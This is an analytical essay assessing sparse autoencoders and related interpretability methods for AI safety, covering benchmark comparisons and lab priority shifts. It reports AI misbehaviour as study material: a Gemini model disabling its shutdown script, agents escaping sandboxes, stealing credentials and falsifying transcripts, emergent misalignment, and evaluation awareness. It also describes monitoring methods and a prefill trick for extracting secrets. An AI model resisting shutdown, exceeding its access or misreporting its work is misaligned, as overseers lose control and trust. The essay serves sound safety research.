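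"Unknown" here means only that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question. The concept itself may be familiar, such as surprise. Finding a danger nobody has imagined, as Elhage and colleagues hoped to do in 2022, is much harder.

Peng and colleagues base their argument on two main successes. One is an earlier study by the same five researchers, which used SAEs to find concepts that predict an outcome, such as clicks on headlines or the party of a congressional speaker. More of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, a prompted language model, or the same procedure without the SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. The other is Anthropic's work on how a model plans rhymes and adds numbers. That work used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a later layer's output, and Peng and colleagues don't mention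 any method that it outperformed.

Peng and colleagues fitted their explanation to existing results, since the main negative studies were out by the end of March 2025. Parts of the idea were older, as Sharkey and colleagues had already distinguished between starting with a network's parts and starting with a concept. But supporters of SAEs had expected them to be good at detection and control as well as discovery. Nanda's 2024 prediction market covered any downstream task and did not distinguish between finding a concept and using one.

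There are exceptions in which SAEs helped people who knew exactly what they were looking for. Benchify used them to avoid regular expressions, and Rakuten used them to find personal data. Peng and colleagues accept that results on known concepts have been improving. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports the same overall pattern from Google DeepMind's work, but Nanda helped run several of the negative studies, so this is partly the same evidence. A better test is whether SAEs still outperform good alternatives at discovery.

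### Finding differences between texts

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to analyse text from any source. They fed each document to Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each latent's highest activation. To compare sets of documents, they counted how many documents in each set activated each latent, then looked at the latents with the largest differences.

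The baselines had a language model read pairs of documents and propose differences. The SAE method found larger differences on average, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. That comparison excludes the cost of training an SAE, because the team reused one that Goodfire had already trained. In another test, the team hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model found them only in some orderings of the texts.

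The method also found a fault in a real open model, Tulu 3. The model's training data paired maths prompts in a particular format with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the model had learned to produce the phrase whenever a prompt used that format. This result is modest but practical, like the question-mark latent that helped DeepMind clean its training data.

A large set of latents also produces many false leads. If two sets of texts did not differ, testing each of the 65,536 latents in Goodfire's SAE at the usual 5% significance level would still flag about 3,300 of them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies SAEs to social science, therefore both generates and tests hypotheses on a large scale.

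Sparse autoencoders' advantage over language models at comparing models shrank when Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues built a better language-model baseline in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, had each method propose differences between the models, and checked the proposals on 500 new prompts. Across three pairs of models, the two methods were about equally accurate, and language models rated their proposals about equally interesting.

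One pair was a small model and a copy trained to give risky financial advice. The language-model method reported that the copy gave "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice. One of the SAE method's hypotheses was that the copy used more connecting words in sentences that encouraged harm. Only the language-model method detected that the copy's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method picked up more specific patterns, such as advice to pursue rapid growth.

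Kempf and colleagues' comparison is the most relevant evidence on discovery for a funder. Jiang and colleagues' comparison had reached level 4 on Casper's scale, where a tool does a useful task better than the alternatives. Because Kempf and colleagues found a tie, the case for level 4 now rests mainly on cost, which was not among their five measures. Both methods they compared analysed only finished text. Neither discovered that another of the models had been trained to assume its user was female, because the assumption almost never showed in its answers. Researchers may have to look at the model's own activations to find something like that.

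### Hidden objectives and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that some teams used SAEs to identify a problem behaviour they had not known about and trace it to the training data. This is close to the audit that supporters of SAEs had in mind, but it was an exercise, so it is at level 3. Reaching level 4 would require evidence that SAEs find such problems more reliably or with fewer resources than other approaches, such as questioning the model or searching its training data.

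Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had an easier task, because they already knew what was wrong. Betley and colleagues had discovered that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The team still had to explain why narrow training had such broad effects.

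The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. It ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activity had increased most. It then turned up each one in the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent.

The latent with the strongest effect of the ten was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. The team proposes that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. Imitating a bad character is one way to produce bad advice, and a model that does this also adopts the character's other habits.

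In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open models. Turning up a single latent produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these latents and retrieved stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

Researchers could probably have found the persona direction without SAEs. The OpenAI team says it made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, but it reports this as an impression, not a measured comparison. Soligo and colleagues (2025) took the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and got a direction that could also increase or decrease misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists other ways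 to reach the same finding, including one based on changes to the models' weights. Some misaligned reasoning models even wrote about having a "bad boy persona", which was a clue in plain text. The SAE added a set of separate, labelled directions that immediately suggested an explanation.

The OpenAI team also proposed using the toxic persona latent as an early warning. Its activity increased when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The score rose above zero once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The latent also became more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored zero on the misalignment test, but in other tests it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

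These results are promising, but they don't show how often the warning would be a false alarm. If a developer's data never exceeded 5% bad examples, the model might stay well behaved and the warning would be wrong. The team had also chosen the latent because it was active in models known to be misaligned, and a new kind of misalignment might need a different one. The team tested whether the method could work without this knowledge by ranking latents using only the training data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, so somebody reading the 100 descriptions might well have noticed them. But the team didn't resolve how to tell which latents matter without a test for the misbehaviour.

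Repairing the misaligned model did not require an SAE. Training it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. The study is strong basic science (level 2) and also demonstrates a possible monitor (level 3).

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the most important safety application so far, an investigation of the model's activations before release. Anthropic had tested the model on 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence against itself. It never misbehaved, but in over 80% of cases its output described the situation as looking like a test. Anthropic could not discard those cases and trust the rest, because the model might also detect tests without revealing this in its output.

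The investigation used both SAEs and simpler methods. For steering, Anthropic used ten SAE latents and four simple vectors, each the difference between the activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The table shows which methods produced each result.

| Result | Method |
|---|---|
| Activity for fake or fictional content grew during training | SAE |
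| Exaggerating the differences from an older model made Claude recognise tests more often and earlier | Comparison of output probabilities |
| Steering away from awareness reduced talk of being tested, and in some cases increased misbehaviour | SAE latents and simple vectors |
| Steering caused several kinds of misbehaviour in longer simulated conversations | At least one SAE latent and one simple vector |
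| Activity on its own weakly predicted misbehaviour, without steering | SAE latents |

All 14 directions reduced how often Claude mentioned being tested. Steering with some of them made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios, compared with about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. When Anthropic steered with ten random latents at the same strength, Claude never misbehaved, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model. The effect did depend on the test, since steering caused no misbehaviour in a set of scenarios about financial crime.

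Nanda used this case to argue for simple methods, saying that subtracting the difference between activations on a single pair of prompts had worked and that ambitious reverse engineering had been useless. His account leaves out the SAE's contribution. Anthropic used it to find that latents for fake content had become more active during training, even when measured only on the prompts, before the model had written anything about a test. One of those latents was also among the most effective for steering. Anthropic found six of the other latents through less systematic searches, which included looking for latents whose directions matched the simple vectors.

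Still, Anthropic could have got its main result without an SAE. The model's own words had already raised the suspicion, and steering with a simple vector was enough to make it delete incriminating files. The investigation as a whole reached level 4, because it helped answer a question about a commercial model that ordinary tests could not settle. Steering in general deserves most of the credit for that. The SAE found and described a change inside the model, but it is less clear that this needed an SAE.

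Anthropic also looked through the latents that had grown most during training and found none for deception or secrecy. It called these experiments "far from airtight" as a way of ruling out strategic deception. That caution is justified because latents often miss cases of the concept they seem to represent.

### Investigations in 2026

SAEs have since become a regular part of Anthropic's safety work. By June 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team typically started from a transcript in which a model had done something worrying and looked for the important latents active in it. The team could then use those latents as probes to monitor other transcripts. For Claude Opus 4.6, the team used contrasting prompts to narrow the latents down to relevant groups.

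The investigation of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that Anthropic decided not to release widely, went further. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and includes a section on "transgressive action" features. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the investigation, lists SAE latents such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to the same site's *Overview*, earlier versions of the model escaped from sandboxes, stole credentials and covered up rule violations, while features for concealment and manipulation were active.

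Here the latents helped explain misbehaviour that people already knew about. Such an explanation can matter a great deal, because a developer should respond differently to a confused model than to one that is hiding something. But a label such as "strategic manipulation" is weak evidence of intent by itself, since labels are often too broad or too narrow. To tell whether this use reaches level 4, we would need to know how much the latents add to a careful reading of the transcripts.

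Reading latents is also slow. If 50 latents are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 25,000 latent activations to look through, many of them about syntax or particular words. Anthropic's fellows program therefore tried turn-averaged SAEs, which learn from the model's average activation over a whole message, so the same answer would produce 50 latent activations.

In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model answered 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while those of the turn-averaged SAE included one for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. But when it had to pick out a message from ten using only the latents, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE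 and 95% with the ordinary one.

Averaging seems to keep the gist but lose the details, which may be a good tradeoff for an auditor. However, both figures come from comparing one SAE with another. The obvious alternative to an SAE is to have a language model read the conversation and describe it, as Kempf and colleagues did.

### Scientific payoffs

Some of the clearest successes for SAEs have little to do with safety. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (October 2026) used SAE latents to match items across formal systems. In one task, they took a maths problem written for the proof checker Lean 4 and looked for the same problem among statements written for another proof checker.

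They describe each statement by its average latent activity, and give more weight to rare latents:

weight = log(N / (1 + n))

Here N is the number of statements and n is the number on which the latent is active. In a set of 1,000 statements, a latent that is active on nine gets a weight of log 100, or about 4.6. Yang and colleagues set negative weights to zero, so a latent that is active on every statement has no effect. They then choose the statement whose weighted latents are most similar to those of the original.

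The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. Each match is scored as 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, and the table reports the average. A perfect score is 1, and always ranking the correct answer second would score 0.5.

| From Lean 4 to | Comparing the text | Raw activations | Random directions, weighted | SAE latents, unweighted | SAE latents, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
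| Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |

The method needs both the learned latents and the weighting. Random directions did much worse, which is useful evidence because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs do well on several standard measures. The method also fits awkwardly with the distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones. It uses the SAE as a good measure of similarity, and nobody names a concept at the start or wants one at the end.

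On formal mathematics, however, SAEs did worse than Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained specifically to find matching texts, which scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on most of these tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included the problems, and point out that their method needs no matched examples. They showed a real advantage over using the raw activations of the model their SAE was trained on, but a smaller one over the alternatives people would consider in practice.

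Anthropic's study of rhyming is also a scientific payoff. Before the model wrote the second line of a couplet, units for a possible rhyme were already active, and changing them confirmed that the model had planned ahead. This surprising finding is a good level-2 result. It could eventually matter for safety, because a model that plans rhymes might plan other things, but it doesn't by itself make any model safer.

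### What would have come anyway?

Research can also help indirectly, through tools, methods and people. The open SAEs are the easiest of these to credit. Yang and colleagues used Gemma Scope and a similar set for Llama, and Jiang and colleagues used Goodfire's, so neither team had to train an SAE from scratch for these uses. The people who paid for those SAEs could not have planned for maths matching. But the value of these tools depends on how people use them, and so far much of that use has been outside safety.

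SAEs also drew attention back to probes. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, built better probes to test SAEs fairly. But linear probes are much older than SAEs, and a funder who wanted better ones could have paid for them directly. The SAE programme therefore gets credit for prompting this work sooner than it would otherwise have happened.

The largest indirect benefit of SAEs may be the skills researchers gained from working on them. Nanda argues that interpretability researchers now contribute more to safety work than any particular method does. They know how to work with a model's activations, how to investigate why it did something, and how easily such investigations go wrong. Many of them learned this partly from SAEs. But they might have learned as much from probes or steering, and some might have done more good in another part of AI safety, as Segerie complained in 2023. A funder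 should therefore credit SAEs only with the skills these researchers would not otherwise have learned, which could be few.

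## Why did laboratories move their effort, and who disagrees?

Google DeepMind cut back its research on SAEs in March 2025, before most of the safety applications appeared. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a broader change of priorities. These two teams had done more than anyone else to make SAEs popular. Google DeepMind's decision can reasonably be read as a judgment about SAEs themselves, but the reasons Anthropic gave were mostly about what AI models had started to do.

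### March 2025: less research on SAEs

Smith and colleagues found it disheartening that SAEs had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, but they wrote that these results were "not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited other teams' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering. They thought the few successes against good baselines came mostly from niche settings. A regular expression, for example, is a simple concept that an SAE probably finds easily.

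The team thought the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense while they might still transform the rest of interpretability. Once that looked unlikely, the team thought SAEs deserved less effort, even if they remained useful for some things. It therefore stopped prioritising work to understand and improve SAEs, but kept using them to explore puzzling behaviour. It moved on to comparing related models, studying models that researchers had trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason in writing before they answer.

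Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell whether the faults of SAEs were fundamental or fixable. They advised people still working on SAEs to pick a known fault, find its cause and check that a change removes it. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with less compute. If latents aren't a model's true units anyway, it may be worth accepting a slightly worse SAE that takes much less compute to train.

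They said they might return to SAE research if they saw an especially important and tractable direction, or significant progress on the core problems. They were right to name conditions, but these are too vague for an outsider to tell whether anyone has met them.

### Nanda's changed outlook

Neel Nanda described a wider change of mind to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. He had gone from seeing a low chance that mechanistic interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". In Wiblin's summary, the most ambitious vision was "probably dead", because Nanda saw no way to understand AI systems deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy very powerful ones. Nanda wanted several imperfect safeguards layered together, and thought that even a moderately reliable way to find deceptive AI would be incredibly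 helpful.

Nanda's new outlook doesn't necessarily mean he expected less from the field overall. To use invented numbers, a 5% chance of a payoff worth 100 and a 50% chance of a payoff worth 10 both have an expected value of 5. Losing to a probe should only slightly disappoint someone hoping for a rare, enormous success, since they expect to see little of use along the way, but a few such losses should start to worry someone who expects regular, moderate successes.

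### December 2025: pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, and urged other researchers to consider doing the same.

A project should now start from a goal that matters for making artificial general intelligence go well and that suits the team's skills. The researchers then choose a proxy task, which is a downstream task linked to safety that they can measure on today's models. Success on the task should convince them that they have made progress towards the goal. One example is the hidden-objective exercise that Marks and colleagues ran. However, a method can succeed on a proxy task without advancing the goal. A lie detector that only detects a model thinking "I should lie now" could do very well on a test and miss real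 strategic deception.

The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing. It also limits open-ended exploration by aiming to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is working. If a project still has no proxy task, the team recommends at most one extension, with its own deadline.

An investigation of a model that resisted being shut down shows how this works. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it could finish them. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused, since it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over the problems,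 it always complied. They stopped there, without using their more elaborate tools. Nanda told Wiblin that he had thought the resistance might be real, while his manager had always expected it to be boring.

Google DeepMind gave two kinds of reason for the change. One was that models had become more interesting, because they now showed hints of scheming and could tell when they were being tested. Researchers could therefore study real examples of behavior they had once only imagined.

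The other reason was disappointment. SAEs and related methods still left large reconstruction errors, with no sign that these would go away. Larger SAEs revealed new concepts in what smaller ones had left out, so the errors were not just noise. If a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to measure what the first part did. An AI agent that works through many steps and uses outside tools also involves far more computation than a single answer.

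The team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 work on SAEs by judging progress on reconstruction and sparsity. In the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' study, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It also said that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as being tested, but in its view the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed otherwise. A remembered forecast is weaker evidence than a recorded one, though the team had little reason to invent a mistake of its own.

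Still, the team called reverse engineering "one bet among several" and did not ask everyone to stop. It was advising on what one more researcher should do, and it said this advice assumed that the main priority is to make advanced AI go well and that research should prove useful within about ten years. The team especially valued work that would prove useful within two to five years, in case powerful AI arrived that soon. It would want quick feedback even if such AI were 20 years away, because it thought long projects usually advance through shorter steps.

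### December 2026: Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had turned towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also taken up new basic research on how models think and generalise.

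One reason was that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A day before Lindsey's update, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Technical primer* (2026), which similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

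Another reason was a growing need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such behaviour, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

None of this implies that SAEs had failed. In June 2026, Anthropic's team was still publishing work on SAEs and calling them "a valuable tool". If written reasoning becomes less informative, methods that read activations, including SAEs, become more valuable. Lindsey's reasons support a shift towards urgent problems, which a team can work on with either SAEs or probes.

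The two announcements also show how quickly a baseline can change. In 2025, Google DeepMind solved its shutdown puzzle by reading the model's written reasoning. By late 2026, Anthropic was worried that this would stop working. A method that is less effective than reading the reasoning today could be more effective on a later model, although it would still have to outperform a probe.

OpenAI already makes simple, practical use of model activations in its internal monitoring. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the first layer, followed by an AI reviewer and an AI agent that investigates suspicious cases.

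Interpretability seems to have played no part in the main reports on OpenAI's most serious incident. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the 91-page report by the evaluator METR and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. The outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

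It seems that reading activations could have helped here. But METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. So the omission is stronger evidence about access to the model than about the value of interpretability.

### Does good research need a plan for impact?

The best-known objection to Google DeepMind's change came from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, in a comment on the announcement. He argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before developing them, and they might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Ngo thought that reasoning about impact and comparative advantage steers people away from the curiosity that leads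 to such discoveries.

Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity led to major discoveries. To judge curiosity as a strategy, a funder would also need to count the people who followed theirs and found nothing important. Ngo's argument shows that a funder who always demands a plan for impact will miss some major discoveries, but it doesn't show how many or how much would be lost by missing them.

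SAEs are also an awkward example for either side, because their supporters had a plan for impact, which was to rule out deception with a full list of features. But the work lacked an early test of progress towards that goal. Someone could accept Ngo's case for curiosity and still want such tests.

Ngo also worried that much of AI safety had given up on solving the problem. He later withdrew some of this wording and said he wanted more scientific work, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let people know in advance whether it had succeeded. He thought engineering approaches might also reduce the risk, but only with luck, and that they could easily do harm.

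Rohin Shah, who had worked on the March post, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thought that monitoring a model's reasoning, or limiting what an untrusted model can do, could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure beforehand. Nanda largely agreed. He didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought incremental work could reduce the risk a great deal. He wrote that a radical new approach might reduce it even more, "or maybe we just waste a ton of time".

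Ngo and Shah disagree mainly about whether incremental safety work does more good than harm on average, and the record of SAEs can't settle that. Funders who share Ngo's view will want to keep paying for ambitious research even after it performs worse than baselines, while those who share Shah's will mostly want it to outperform them.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* responds to the criticism that it chases quick wins at the expense of breakthroughs with "We think this might be true!" The team also said its members disagreed about how much basic science to do. It wanted some researchers to follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did so because they enjoy it. It was unsure whether too many were working on ambitious reverse engineering in particular.

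The available numbers are rough but fit the team's impression. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, whereas Wiblin put all of mechanistic interpretability at hundreds of people. The categories are loose, since the review lists Lee Sharkey and Dario Amodei under pragmatic interpretability even though both have been associated with more ambitious aims.

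The strongest evidence against strict rules comes from Google DeepMind's favourite example, the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that opens the announcement. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did that work, starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries many tools until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. Google DeepMind acknowledged this, but thought that Lindsey's team had good reasons to relax the rules and that most readers did not. That may be true, but the best example of pragmatic interpretability still came from people who explored first and looked for a task later.

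Another commenter supported the use of tasks but questioned which ones to choose. One simple way to make a model reveal a secret is to write the first words of its answer for it, such as "My secret plan is". This works well on current models, but the commenter expected future models to recognise the trick, so tests on today's models would overstate how well it will work when it matters. Tests on models that researchers have trained to expect the trick might be more informative. Someone replied that real models are preferable wherever they offer a good substitute for the future problem, as Sonnet 4.5 did, because specially trained models may behave unnaturally.

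David Bau, an academic interpretability researcher, replied at more length in his essay *In Defense of Curiosity*. Another essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, appeared four days after the announcement.

### The pragmatic trap

Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) that pragmatic interpretability combines the disadvantages of two approaches. Interpretability research can succeed by explaining how a model works or by improving a measure such as the rate of deception. A steering vector may reduce deception without explaining it, and a real discovery may have no immediate use. A researcher who studies activations must run expensive experiments, then compete with someone who only rewrites a prompt. If funders keep only the projects that beat this baseline, they select projects regardless of whether anyone learned anything from them.

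This is a reasonable warning, and the history of SAEs offers some support. Anthropic's discovery that Claude plans its rhymes would get no credit if research were judged only by whether it outperformed prompting. But Google DeepMind asks for comparisons with baselines when researchers propose a new method, not for every project. Researchers who claim to understand something can instead test a prediction that isn't obvious. For example, if one direction controls refusals, a model should comply once that direction is removed. The danger is that funders will find it easier to compare scores than to judge whether a prediction was surprising.

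Yogesh's main example is less convincing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Yogesh argues that this method gives no real understanding because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. Yogesh also argues that it may fail as a safety tool because the first model can describe thoughts that the activation doesn't contain.

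Both faults are real, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge them. But AI agents that used the method did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic also used it before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and it revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, which is sensible given the risk of invented explanations. So the method gives a weak account of how a model works but has already had some success on a practical task. After leading one of the main negative studies of SAEs, Kantamneni developed another way to read activations without labels.

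### Withdrawal as evidence about a method

How much should an outside funder learn from the bare fact that a laboratory has cut back on a method? That depends on how often laboratories cut back on methods that would have paid off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they withdraw from 60% of the methods that will never pay off and from 30% of those that will, because they run short of time or see better opportunities elsewhere. A funder who had given the method an even chance should then lower it to one in three:

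0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = ⅓

The likelihood ratio of the withdrawal is 0.3/0.6, or ½. If a second laboratory withdraws for independent reasons, the chance falls from one in three to one in five, but if it only copies the first, the chance doesn't change.

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's judgements were not independent. Google DeepMind thanked Jack Lindsey, Sam Marks and Josh Batson of Anthropic for comments on drafts of its December 2025 announcement, and listed Lindsey and Marks among the people who had influenced its views. The announcement's main example was Anthropic's work. The two teams had plainly been exchanging ideas by then, so a funder shouldn't count Anthropic's update a year later as a separate judgement.

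A funder who has already read the experiments should also be careful not to count them again when weighing *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, because much of what persuaded the eight people who signed it was already public. Six of them had also written the March post with the negative results, and a seventh, Josh Engels, had worked on the study of 113 datasets.

Their decision adds some information. People who have spent a year on a method usually know of failures they never wrote up, and the March post included results that the team hadn't thought suitable for a paper. Their reputations were also tied to SAEs, which gave them reason to put off admitting disappointment. One commenter thanked Nanda for explaining the change and said that most people "pivot quietly". If that is right, outsiders see only some of the changes in direction and don't learn the reasons for the rest.

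Imitation may also have affected the earlier enthusiasm. The same commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of genius worship, particularly around Chris Olah. Many readers disagreed with the comment. But if people took up SAEs partly because respected researchers did, the method's popularity was weaker evidence for it than it seemed, and some people may now abandon it for the same reason.

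Google DeepMind prefers work that pays off within five years, which gives it a reason to avoid slow research even if that research would eventually succeed. A funder with a 20-year horizon should give less weight to a withdrawal made for that reason. But SAEs' failures to beat probes and prompts count against them on any timeline.

The influence of product needs is harder to judge. Google DeepMind denied that it had changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, and said it had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. Outsiders such as Stephen Casper and Buck Shlegeris had argued for a similar approach, which makes the denial more believable. Anthropic's interest in investigating incidents does follow from its needs as a company that deploys AI. That interest may be good for safety, but the need to investigate incidents is a reason to do more of that work and gives little evidence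 about whether slower research would succeed.

Comparative advantage can also lead a laboratory away from a useful method. According to the announcement, it was much easier to have a large impact on the interpretability of reasoning models than on SAEs, partly because fewer people had worked on it. This is advice about where the next researcher should work. If enough people follow it, SAEs will become neglected, and any lack of progress on them will be partly because too few people are working on them.

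"Withdrawal" is too strong a word for what happened at Google DeepMind. On 22 December 2025, three weeks after the announcement, the laboratory introduced Gemma Scope 2, which includes new SAEs. A funder who dropped SAEs entirely in response to the news would have gone further than the laboratory did.

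## Which early signals pointed to the outcome?

The outcome was mixed. SAEs lost most direct comparisons with simpler methods, yet Anthropic still uses them in safety investigations. When the company introduced a newer tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it wrote that it had learned a great deal from older tools such as SAEs, but that they "don't speak for themselves". An early signal that SAEs would be useless would therefore have been wrong.

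By mid-2024, less than a year after the first major papers, an outsider could have noticed eight warning signs. A warning sign is informative only if it is more common among methods that disappoint than among methods that prove useful. One case isn't enough to establish that, so it helps to compare two older methods. Saliency maps were popular and then disappointed many people, while linear probes drew less excitement and proved useful.

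### Eight warning signs in SAE research

The headline papers rarely compared SAEs with the tools a safety team would otherwise use. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues compared latents mainly with neurons and with other ways of splitting up activations. Neither group tested whether latents beat a probe at detection. Stephen Casper complained about this in *EIS XIII* in May 2024. A year earlier, he had told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that benchmarks and practical applications make it much easier than exploration does to see whether a field is progressing, even if the results are muddled. A missing comparison is a bad sign because a team whose method clearly won would have every reason to publish the result. This sign would have predicted that SAEs would do badly in many of the first proper comparisons, as they did in early 2025. But few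 people had tried such comparisons by mid-2024, which made their absence weaker evidence.

Casper also objected to hand-picked examples, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and noted that Anthropic's paper left out earlier work on "interpretability illusions", in which an explanation of a neuron seems right on one dataset and fails on another. From these criticisms, a reader could have predicted that typical latents would be less reliable than the famous ones, and that some labels would fail on unfamiliar text. *AxBench* and the latent for living rooms showed that both predictions were right. But the criticism was only partly fair to the field as a whole, because both of the main 2023 papers had also reported on latents that nobody had hand-picked. A funder could have learned more from those than from the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

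The third sign was that progress came mostly on proxy measures, and few people objected to this at the time. Lucius Bushnaq argued in 2024 that one popular measure hid a lot of damage to the model, but Google DeepMind didn't call its own reliance on reconstruction and sparsity a mistake until December 2025. This sign was a reason to expect that newer SAE designs wouldn't be much better at practical tasks, which turned out to be roughly true for probing. It was little help in predicting whether SAEs in general would be useful.

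SAEs also left much of the model's behaviour unexplained. Ryan Greenblatt raised this problem in December 2023, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledged in their May 2024 paper that their inventory of latents was far from complete. Two days later, in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) asked how many latents should be active at once. The rule of thumb had been 20 to 100 per token, and Anthropic's average was somewhere below 300. Joseph Bloom, another SAE researcher, replied that the true number might be very high. If it is, an SAE limited to a few active latents has to leave some concepts out or merge them. There was therefore clear reason to predict that researchers wouldn't soon have a complete list of a model's concepts, and so couldn't use one to rule out deception. That prediction has held up so far, but it didn't count against more modest uses of SAEs.

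Bricken and colleagues' estimates showed in October 2023 that SAEs would be expensive. That would have been reason to expect slow feedback and reliance on a few shared SAEs. Both happened, and the reliance on shared SAEs is why most of the negative results of 2025 came from studies of Gemma Scope's SAEs. An SAE also has to beat a probe by enough to justify the expense, although the expense doesn't make it less accurate.

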